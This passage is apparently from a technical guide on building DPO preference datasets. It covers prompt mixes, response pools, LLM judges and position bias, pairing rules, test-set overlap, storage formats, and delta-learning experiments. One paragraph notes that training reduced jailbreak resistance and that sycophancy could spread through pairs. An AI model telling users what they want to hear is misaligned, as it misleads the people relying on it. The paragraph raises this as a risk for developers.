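The prompts should cover the requests the finished model will get. Developers often start with their SFT prompts, which usually cover those requests already. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a preference dataset of 271,409 triplets in which about half the prompts come from the SFT stage. In a separate comparison, prompts that SFT had not used gave slightly better results than reused ones, and the best dataset contained both. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, hold back 10% of their SFT prompts for DPO. They add prompts with extra constraints and prompts that an earlier version of the model answered badly.

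New prompts seem to help more than extra pairs from old ones. Tülu 3 built datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs from the same UltraFeedback responses, which cover about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Training on the largest dataset gave no better average score than training on the smallest, and scores on three benchmarks were lower. Adding distinct prompts did improve the model.

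The best mix of topics is hard to predict. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family, found that adding coding prompts lowered scores on coding benchmarks. The team compared nine hand-made mixes with random sampling. It also limited WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to 35% of the prompts.

### Gathering the responses

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both adapted the pipeline from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which collected 63,967 prompts and, for each one, drew four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool deliberately included several sizes of the same model family, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad responses. If a family's only member were a very strong model, its style would go with high scores, and DPO could learn the style instead of the quality.

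Later teams changed the pool to suit stronger models. Tülu 3 replaced older models with newer ones and added samples from its own SFT model. Olmo 3 has weak models answer every prompt, because a pool of uniformly strong models gave pairs with too little contrast. Wang and colleagues take one response from each outside model, which always chooses the most likely next token, and sample several varied responses from their own models.

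Some pipelines skip the random draw and always pair the same strong model with the same weak one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that using several such pairs works better than using one. In one set of runs, the average benchmark gain was 0.55% with a single pair, 0.79% with a mixture of pairs and 1.45% after adding further models. Some benchmark scores rose and others fell, so this is weak evidence.

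A developer can also construct a bad response on purpose. For nearly 20,000 of the Tülu 3 triplets, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and a response to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original. If the original asks for a summary in three sentences without jargon, the rejected response might be a good summary full of jargon. These pairs need no judge, and they isolate the skill the developer wants to teach.

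### Judging the responses

Wang and colleagues check responses with programs wherever possible. The programs run code against unit tests, compare maths answers with known solutions, and test whether responses meet the prompt's constraints. A language model rates only the open-ended responses, from 0 to 10.

The way a developer questions a language-model judge affects the labels. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written standard for every score and a reason for each rating. GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together so that it would rate them consistently. It also gave each response a single overall score, judging it alone. A reward model trained with the aspect scores matched 65.2% of the human choices in WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, compared with 62.0% for one trained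 with the overall scores. On three other datasets, the two were within one point of each other. The gain may come from scoring the aspects separately or from judging the responses side by side, since the comparison changed both.

Most pipelines average the aspect scores, which can hide a serious flaw. A response rated 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following but 3 for honesty and truthfulness averages 4, the same as a response rated 4 on everything. A developer who cares about truthfulness could require a minimum truthfulness score for chosen responses.

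The choice among strong judges seems to matter less. The Tülu 3 team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The team picked GPT-4o, partly for its price and convenience. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of labelling all 271,000 Tülu 3 prompts at about $10,000, or just under 4 cents each.

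A reward model is cheaper to run on large numbers of responses, but it is less reliable on prompts unlike its training prompts. Geng and colleagues skip judging and assume that the larger of two models in a family wrote the better response. Some of those labels will be wrong, and each pair also reflects any other differences between the two models.

Language-model judges tend to favour responses in a particular position, often the first. Suppose a judge picks the better of two responses 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. If the order is shuffled, a single judgement is right 80% of the time. If the developer asks in both orders and keeps only the pairs on which the verdicts agree, 66% of the pairs remain and about 95% of their labels are right. The last two figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic because a judge that misreads a response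 will probably misread it in both orders. Shuffling needs no extra judgements, and it matters most when the responses come from different sources. A script that always lists the response from the developer's own model first would turn position bias into a preference for that model.

### Turning scores into pairs

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and a judge has scored five responses from 0 to 10:

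| Response | Written by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A large outside model | 9 |
| P2 | A mid-sized outside model | 8 |
| O1 | The developer's own model | 9 |
| O2 | The developer's own model | 6 |
| O3 | The developer's own model | 3 |

The common pairing rules give quite different triplets:

| Rule | Resulting pairs |
|---|---|
| Every pair with a winner | Nine pairs, all except P1 with O1 |
| Highest score over a random lower one (Tülu 3) | P1 or O1 over one of P2, O2 and O3 |
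| Highest score over the lowest | P1 or O1 over O3 |
| High-scoring response over the model's own mistakes (TeleChat2) | O1 over O2, O1 over O3 |
| Gap above 2.2, own responses only (rejection sampling) | O1 over O2, O1 over O3, O2 over O3 |

The Tülu 3 rule gives varied rejected responses, but here it would pick P2 a third of the time, and a one-point gap may just be noise in the judge's scores. Using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one avoids this, and the Olmo 3 team used this rule for its judged pairs.

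Wang and colleagues required the chosen response in each TeleChat2 triplet to have the highest score for its prompt and at least 8 points. If responses tied for the highest score, they chose one from their own models. The rejected response had to come from their own models and score at least 2 points lower than the chosen one. They set this margin because the judge's scores are unstable. Each prompt could contribute up to four pairs, and the process produced 98,273 triplets.

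The rule makes the model train on its own mistakes. But it also tends to remove the hardest prompts from the dataset, because a prompt on which no response reaches 8 contributes no pairs. And if O1 had scored 8, P1 would have been the chosen response in both pairs, and the developer's own model would have supplied both rejected responses. When that happens across a dataset, DPO can teach the model whatever distinguishes the outside models' writing, as it did with the opening phrase in the earlier example.

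The last rule in the table comes from Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, who call it rejection sampling. They draw 16 responses per prompt from one SFT model, score them with a reward model and compare all 120 possible pairs. A pair stays in the dataset if

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two rewards, $\tau$ is a temperature that sets the scale and $\eta$ is the threshold. This is the same as requiring a gap of more than $\tau \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is 2.2 for $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.9$. The rule has no minimum quality, so O2 becomes a chosen response with a score of 6.

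In tests by Khaki and colleagues, the threshold rule beat pairing the best response with the worst, which beat pairing the best with a random one. But the threshold rule also produced more triplets than the other two methods, so the comparison doesn't show that its pairs were individually better.

### Checks before training

If the chosen and rejected responses are identical, their implicit rewards are always equal and their gradients cancel, so training on the triplet wastes computation. Ties in the scores are common. Four responses to each of 63,967 prompts allow 383,802 pairs, but Cui and colleagues count 340,025 in UltraFeedback, and ties presumably account for most of the missing 11%. All the triplets from one prompt should go into the same set, whether training or validation, because splitting them makes the validation loss look better than it should.

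A developer can check for wrong labels by having people label 200 random pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they agree with the judge on 80% of pairs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Agreement of 80% would be good, given that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

Programs can check some labels in bulk. The Tülu 3 team generated over 66,000 triplets whose prompts contained constraints that a program could verify, and found that only about 26,000 of the chosen responses obeyed them. The other labels may still have been correct, since the rejected response may have been even worse, but DPO would still favour responses that broke the constraints. Adding the verified triplets raised the score on IFEval, a test of such constraints, by only 1 point and slightly lowered the overall average. The final dataset used unverified triplets.

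**Overlap with test sets.** UltraFeedback includes every prompt from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, so a model trained on the original version has been trained on the test questions. The Tülu 3 team removed those prompts and searched its other data for similar overlaps. The team counted a token in a test question as matched if it was part of an eight-token run that also appeared in a training prompt. It counted a question as overlapping with the training data if more than half of the question's tokens matched the same prompt.

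This catches many questions that differ only in their numbers. If one number changes in the middle of a 20-token question, the other 19 tokens still match. But if the 7th and 14th tokens change, no run of eight matching tokens remains and the match falls to zero. Matching on meaning could find such cases in principle, but the team found it couldn't reliably distinguish paraphrases from questions on similar topics. The Olmo 3 team used the same approach, but ignored stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which had caused false matches.

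Before filtering, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens (roughly 400 words) longer than the rejected one in about one in five of Olmo 3's pairs. The 80th percentile of the length difference was 538 tokens for the judged pairs and 564 for pairs labelled by model size. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn pairs, but not in the others, since longer answers tend to help with reasoning tasks.

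A quick way to measure length bias is to count how often the chosen response is the longer one. If it is longer in 70% of the pairs, DPO can reduce its loss considerably by making answers longer. Developers should also check each record against the trainer's length limit, because a trainer that cuts off longer texts may remove the conclusion that made a response the better one. Wang and colleagues use only samples shorter than 8,192 tokens, and the limit for Tülu 3 was 2,048 tokens.

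**Unwanted content.** Responses from other models sometimes name the company that made the model. The Olmo 3 team removes such a response when it is the chosen response but keeps it when it is the rejected one, reasoning that a flawed rejected response may add useful contrast.

### The stored record

*Dataset formats and types*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for the TRL training library, defines a preference record by three fields, "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". Each field holds either plain text or a list of messages, each with a role, such as user or assistant, and content.

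The prompt can have a field of its own (an explicit prompt) or be repeated at the start of both responses (an implicit prompt). For a conversation in which the user asks a question, gets an answer and asks a follow-up, the fields contain:

| Field | Explicit prompt | Implicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | First question, first answer, follow-up question | Absent |
| Chosen | The better second answer | The whole conversation, ending with the better second answer |
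| Rejected | The worse second answer | The whole conversation, ending with the worse second answer |

The Olmo 3 team built multi-turn pairs in which only the last answer differs, so that each judgement would concern a single answer. If two conversations diverge earlier, one may have the better first answer and the other the better second, and a single label can't record both preferences.

Hugging Face recommends explicit prompts for DPO and implicit ones for training a reward model. Explicit prompts are safer to store, because joining a prompt to its responses is easy, while separating them again can introduce errors. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* describes a function that recovers the prompt by taking the longest beginning that the chosen and rejected texts share. This works well with lists of messages, where the function compares whole turns, but with plain text, if one answer begins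 with "blue" and the other with "black", the letters "bl" end up in the prompt.

Moving words shared by both responses into the prompt has little effect on the standard DPO loss, because those words add the same log ratio to both responses and cancel out. But a word cut in half may be tokenized differently, and the recovered prompt is wrong for anyone who wants to sample new responses to it. The model developer Liquid AI also recommends explicit prompts in its fine-tuning documentation, and advises converting datasets that lack them before training.

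Before training, a *chat template* turns the list of messages into one continuous text, with markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. The choice of template affects results. In a Tülu 3 experiment, five templates gave SFT models average scores between 51.6 and 53.0. Templates also differ between models, so it is best to store the messages without one, which lets the same file work for any model. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the DPO trainer applies the template automatically to lists of messages. A developer who stores conversations as plain text has to add the right markers, or the model will train on text formatted differently from what it receives in use.

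Hosted services can do some of this work. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to its training service Tinker, lists three ready-made preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. It warns that the starting model should already write text similar to the dataset's. If the model doesn't, the guide suggests a light round of SFT or collecting pairs from the model's own responses.

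### What to record about each triplet

The three fields are enough to train on, but not to repair a dataset or find out why it failed. The developer should save more than that during collection:

| Information | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| All responses and their scores, including unused ones | The developer can apply a different pairing rule without paying for new labels |
| The author of each response, with the model version and sampling settings | If one model turns out to have a bad habit, its responses can be found and removed |
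| The judge's version, instructions, individual scores and order of responses | Contradictory labels can be explained, and position bias can be measured |
| The source and licence of each prompt | A withdrawn or restricted source can be removed, and new test sets checked for overlap |
| Token probabilities for the model's own samples | Reinforcement learning methods that use importance weights need them |

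Details such as which model wrote each response belong in separate columns, linked to the triplet by an identifier, so that they stay out of the training text. The developer should then count how often each model's responses are chosen and rejected, because the policy can learn a model's habits if the imbalance is large.

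## How good the chosen and rejected responses need to be

Excellent responses cost more to produce than mediocre ones, so a developer has to decide whether to spend more on the chosen or the rejected responses. In 2025, Pan and colleagues argued that the quality of the chosen response largely determines how well DPO works, while Geng and colleagues argued that a clear difference between the two responses can be enough to improve a model, even one that already writes better responses than either of them. Both teams used the same checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, for their main experiments, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

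### Changing one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one series of runs they kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. In the other they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. The table shows their results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

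| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2.0 | TruthfulQA | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
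| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5, while changing the rejected responses moved it only between 33.6 and 36.5. The pattern was similar on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, where better chosen responses raised the score from 15.2 to 20.9 and changing the rejected ones moved it between 19.2 and 20.9.

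The contrast is much smaller on the other four benchmarks. Improving the chosen response from low to best added 2.9 points to their average, and worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.2. The chosen response therefore matters much more than the rejected one mainly on AlpacaEval, where a language model is the judge. Pan and colleagues see no steady trend as the rejected response gets worse, but on UltraFeedback the AlpacaEval score rose slightly with each drop in its quality.

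### Separating quality from the gap

When the rejected response stays the same, a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two. To separate the effect of the better response from that of the wider gap, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. The rewards are negative, but only their differences matter.

| Average reward of chosen responses | Average gap to rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
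|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

With the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses at about 3.5 points, raising the chosen responses' reward by 2.2 points added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap by 1.6 points added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, and widening it by 3.2 added 0.8. The paper's larger figures for the effect of the gap, 3.0 and 4.6 points, come from datasets whose chosen responses also differed in quality.

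If DPO's gains come mostly from the chosen responses, SFT on those responses should do nearly as well. As an earlier section described, the team found that DPO acts much like SFT when the chosen responses stay fixed and the policy itself generates the rejected ones. Ordinary DPO also had only a small advantage on AlpacaEval, where it scored 36.5 when trained on the best-over-worst pairs and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. But DPO was 5.1 points ahead on TruthfulQA, 3.3 on IFEval and 3.2 on MMLU, so the rejected responses did contribute something that SFT couldn't.

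Pan and colleagues also doubt that DPO can take a model far beyond its chosen responses, because their formula based on the ratio of chosen to rejected responses can amount to copying the chosen ones when $\beta = 1$. But at the smaller values developers normally use, the formula exaggerates the differences between the two kinds of response, so the policy may still go beyond its data.

### Learning from two weak responses

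Geng and colleagues tested that possibility. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Then they trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs.

| Average of eight benchmarks | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
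|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitating weaker models seriously harmed the model, while DPO on the same pairs improved it slightly. The team's explanation, the *delta learning hypothesis*, is that a pair can show the model in which direction to improve even if both responses are worse than the model's own.

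The clearest demonstration uses a quality that a program can count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average, and every response in these runs contained fewer:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
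| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the difference within the pair must be responsible. Nothing in the pairs indicated how many headings would be too many, and the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. The same kind of extrapolation led to a better response in the earlier example by Song and colleagues, but this result shows that it can also make responses absurd.

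To test general quality, the team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It then trained the 8B model (8 billion parameters) to prefer its own answers, so by design the chosen responses couldn't be better than what the model already wrote. The model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. A gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance, but DPO on the reversed pairs gave 63.2, which makes a real effect more likely.

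### Why the errors of two weak models can partly cancel

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The correct rule and each model are directions in a high-dimensional space. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. The cosine of that angle is 0.81 for a model that is 80% accurate, 0.59 at 70% and 0.31 at 60%.

Suppose a student that is 80% accurate trains to prefer a 70% accurate teacher's labels to those of a 60% accurate one. On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. This difference has a component of $0.59 - 0.31 = 0.28$ towards the correct rule, which is positive even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

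The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, errors in random directions rarely match the direction of the student's own, so limited training helps more than it harms. In more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies improve the student. Training for too long lets the teachers' errors build up and can undo the benefit.

The 90% figure depends on drawing the teachers' errors at random. Two language models may instead differ in the same way on every prompt, for example in how they format answers, and the theorem does not guarantee that such a difference is harmless.

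### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

In the practical test, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and starting checkpoint but replaced its responses and labels. They had one small model write every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. No judge compared the responses. When a 3B model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the computation needed for Tülu 3's responses.

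| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average of ten other benchmarks | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 12.2 | 61.7 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 15.8 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 24.9 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 32.8 | 66.1 | 63.0 |

The best of the three small-model datasets beat Tülu 3's data by 0.4 points, but the lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval, so the result is best treated as a tie. The same recipe also worked on another checkpoint, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0. The judged dataset made for that model raised it to 54.8.

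Calling Qwen 2.5 3B "weak" needs some qualification. Its average score is almost the same as the Tülu checkpoint's, but it scores 63.1 on a maths benchmark where the checkpoint scores 31.2. Some of the checkpoint's improvement in maths may have come from learning from a model that was better at maths. Other gains are harder to explain this way. On IFEval, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 64.0, below the checkpoint's 71.3, yet training on the pairs raised the checkpoint to 78.6.

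The labels did not have to be perfect either. GPT-4o rated the larger model's response as better in 80.5% of the pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

A larger model isn't better at everything, though. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) less well than the 1.5B model, with an average score of 57.6 against 71.1. On this measure, the chosen responses came from the worse model. Training on the pairs lowered the checkpoint's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Tülu 3's data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts probably account for part of the fall. A habit such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) could spread in the same way if the larger model has more of it.

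### A threshold for the chosen response

Geng and colleagues then measured how the gap and the chosen response's quality each affect the result. They took seven Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, with the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

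The quality of the chosen response also mattered, up to a point. Chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is 11.4 points weaker than the Tülu checkpoint on average, gave the smallest gain. Those from the 3B model, which is about level with the checkpoint, gave a gain roughly three times as large. Moving up to the 72B model added little, even though the comparison favours larger models. It uses the best dataset for each chosen model, and larger models have more datasets because there are more smaller models to pair them with.

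On this evidence, the chosen responses should be roughly as good as what the model already writes. Beyond that level, a clear gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than improving the chosen ones further. This partly reconciles the two papers. Some of Pan and colleagues' weaker chosen responses may fall below that level, which would explain why better ones helped so much. Their wider gaps may have helped little because the narrow ones were already wide enough. It is hard to be sure, because the two teams measured quality on different scales.

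The threshold doesn't explain the AlpacaEval scores in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which kept rising all the way to the best responses. Geng and colleagues' own results show the same sensitivity. Replacing the 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs with 3B-over-1.5B pairs added 20.3 points on AlpacaEval but only 2.5 on the average of the other ten benchmarks. Perhaps the qualities that appeal to a judge, such as tone and layout, are easy to copy from good examples. A developer who mainly cares about how answers read has good reason to pay for excellent chosen responses. For maths or following constraints, adequate chosen responses may be enough if they are clearly better than the rejected ones.

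Training can fail even when both responses are good. Pairing the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or 14B model made the Tülu checkpoint worse than before DPO. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during these runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since size is a poor guide to which of two strong models answered a given prompt better. Pan and colleagues' best-over-high pairs didn't have this problem, perhaps because a reward model had compared the individual responses.

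### How Olmo 3 combined the two kinds of pairs

*Olmo 3*, released in November 2025, applied delta learning at a larger scale. One version of the model reasons at length before it answers. Few open models did this at the time, so the team couldn't assemble a varied pool for a judge to compare. Instead, they paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B.

| 7B reasoning model | Average of ten benchmarks |
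|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 |
| After more SFT, on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The drop after SFT is surprising, because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, and SFT on responses from stronger models had helped in the experiments on the Tülu checkpoint. The Olmo 3 team suspects that its checkpoint had already learned from better reasoning than Qwen3 32B's. Whatever the reason, you evidently can't tell from a model's benchmark scores whether its responses are still worth imitating.

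DPO helped most with competition maths and coding. The score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The benefit remained after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model scored 74.1 when this training followed DPO and 71.9 when it followed SFT directly, with one run of each.

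For the version that answers without lengthy reasoning, the team could compare several kinds of pairs:

| Training data for the 7B model | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| Preference data from the previous Olmo generation | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs from newer, stronger models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring response as rejected | 57.4 |
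| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 |

Using a better judge and better models did not improve results until the team deliberately made the rejected responses worse. Judged and unjudged pairs then reached nearly the same average score, but the unjudged pairs improved maths more and the judged pairs improved instruction following more.

Combining judged and unjudged pairs worked better than using either alone, but much of the lead comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The combination scored 66.9 on it, compared with 49.5 and 53.6 for the two kinds separately. On the other eight benchmarks, the combination beat the unjudged pairs by 1.0 point and the judged pairs by 1.6. That is still a useful gain, especially since unjudged pairs take so little effort to add.

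More pairs weren't always better. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic puzzle test peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 unjudged pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point, so the team tuned dataset size along with the learning rate. It also accepted lower maths scores after DPO in return for shorter answers, and found that models with shorter answers did better after reinforcement learning.

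### Where a single pair of models falls short

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, published in October 2026, tests the recipe on a wider range of small models. The team started from a judged dataset of responses from many models, kept the prompts, and replaced every pair with a chosen response from Qwen3 4B and a rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B. The table shows the change in each model's average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

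| Model in training | Original judged pairs | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Four other pairs of models did little better. The team tested these pairs on four of the six models, which each gained between 0.14 and 0.82 points on average across all five pairs. The judged data did better almost every time. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B, which gained 0.80 points when Gemma 2 27B wrote the chosen responses and Gemma 2 9B wrote the rejected ones.

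A mismatch between the prompts and these models doesn't explain the result. The team checked this with OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was made for. The judged pairs raised its average by 4.80 points, while the single-generator pairs lowered it by 0.14.

The paper attributes the problem to features that reveal which model wrote a response. Suppose the model behind the chosen responses shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the model behind the rejected ones in a share $p_r$. Someone who guesses the chosen response from that feature alone, and tosses a coin when both or neither response has it, will be right with probability

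$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, guessing that the response with bullet points is the chosen one, and guessing at random when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time without considering quality. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. An overall average can also hide the difference. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points 60 percentage points more often in maths and 60 points less often in creative writing. In a dataset split evenly between the two subjects, bullet points are equally common in chosen and rejected responses, but a guess based on both bullet points and subject is still right 80% of the time.

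Using a varied pool of models and a judge weakens these clues but can't remove them all. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

Several observations support this account:

- Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In the judged data, the chosen response was longer in 55%.
- On maths problems, a simple classifier that received only formatting features, such as bold text and answer markers, could tell chosen from rejected responses. It ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and essentially every time for another.
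- During training on single-generator pairs, the implicit reward ranked the chosen response higher about 27% more often than during training on judged pairs. The models were learning to identify the chosen responses without improving much on benchmarks.

This evidence is indirect, because the team didn't remove the clues and train again to test whether they caused the poor results. Length can't fully explain those results either. The loss divides each log ratio by the number of tokens, and pairs of OLMo 2 models still gave small gains despite having no bias towards longer chosen responses.

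The learning rate also affected the results. A rate of $10^{-6}$ often did severe damage with single-generator pairs, and the team later tried rates as low as $10^{-8}$. The runs in the table used the higher range, which may have worsened some of the losses. A very low rate avoids damage partly by changing the model very little.

The same recipe can work, because training on chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B raised the Olmo 3 checkpoint's score by 5.7 points. In the October 2026 experiments, the same pair of models changed the scores of four small models by between −0.14 and +0.32 points. The checkpoint, prompts and training settings all differed, so it is hard to identify the cause. The size of the trained model can't fully explain the difference, since the 7B and 8B models did poorly too.

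Some of the pairs also look unpromising given Geng and colleagues' own findings. Gemma 2 9B, which supplied some of the rejected responses, was far stronger than the models being trained. OLMo2-1B-SFT was trained to reject responses from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the same model, which scores 67.5 on GSM8K compared with 51.9 for OLMo2-1B-SFT. Those runs lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average by 0.44 and 0.88 points.

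### More models without a judge

The October 2026 team also tested whether variety alone would help, using two mixtures without a judge. One drew the chosen responses from three large models and the rejected ones from four smaller models. The other sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores and took the two responses from different tiers.

| Model in training | One pair of models (average of five) | Seven models, large over small | Nine models in three tiers | Judged pairs |
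|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Apart from the judged data, the nine models also worked best for Qwen2 1.5B, whose results appeared in the section on collecting triplets. One likely reason is that the middle tier supplied both chosen and rejected responses, so a model's style was no longer a reliable clue to the label. In the mixture of seven, each model supplied only chosen or only rejected responses. The benefit was mostly in following instructions, and scores elsewhere sometimes fell. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on GSM8K.

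### Setting a quality bar

A developer can check both the threshold and the gap before training by having the same judge score the model's own response, the chosen response and the rejected response for about 1,000 prompts, without knowing which is which. If scores on a scale from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1, each average would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to show a gap of 0.55 clearly.

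If the chosen responses score well below the model's own, the developer should improve them first. If they are at least as good as the model's own but score only slightly above the rejected responses, using a weaker source of rejected responses is the easier fix, and it worked for Olmo 3. If even the rejected responses score well above the model's own, SFT on the chosen responses may be the safer way to start. The developer should calculate these average scores separately for each important skill, including safety, because a model that is better overall may be worse at one of them.

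Pairs from one large model and one small one are easy enough to try, but the trial should include a same-sized set of pairs in which a judge picked the chosen and rejected responses. When no judge is available, using several models of different strengths helps, with the mid-strength models writing both chosen and rejected responses.

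## Training on other models' responses and spotting trouble

Before training on other models' responses, a developer should check how likely the starting model would be to write them. This takes one pass over the dataset and no sampling. For each response, the developer adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the starting model and divides by the number of tokens, because long responses have low totals regardless of quality.

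For example, a chosen response of 60 tokens might have a log-probability of −120, and a rejected response of 80 tokens might have −80. The averages are then −2 and −1 per token, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 14% and 37%. If the model's own samples average −0.5 per token, or 61%, both responses are unusual for the model, and the chosen one is more unusual.

A low average isn't necessarily a fault. The response may contain a better argument than the model usually produces, or just have an unfamiliar layout. It may also be in the wrong chat template, which is worth ruling out first. Reading twenty of the least likely responses should help distinguish these cases.

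### Choosing the reference model

The reference model is normally the starting SFT checkpoint. If the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, then using the result as both the starting policy and the reference model. This brings the reference model closer to the model that generated the responses.

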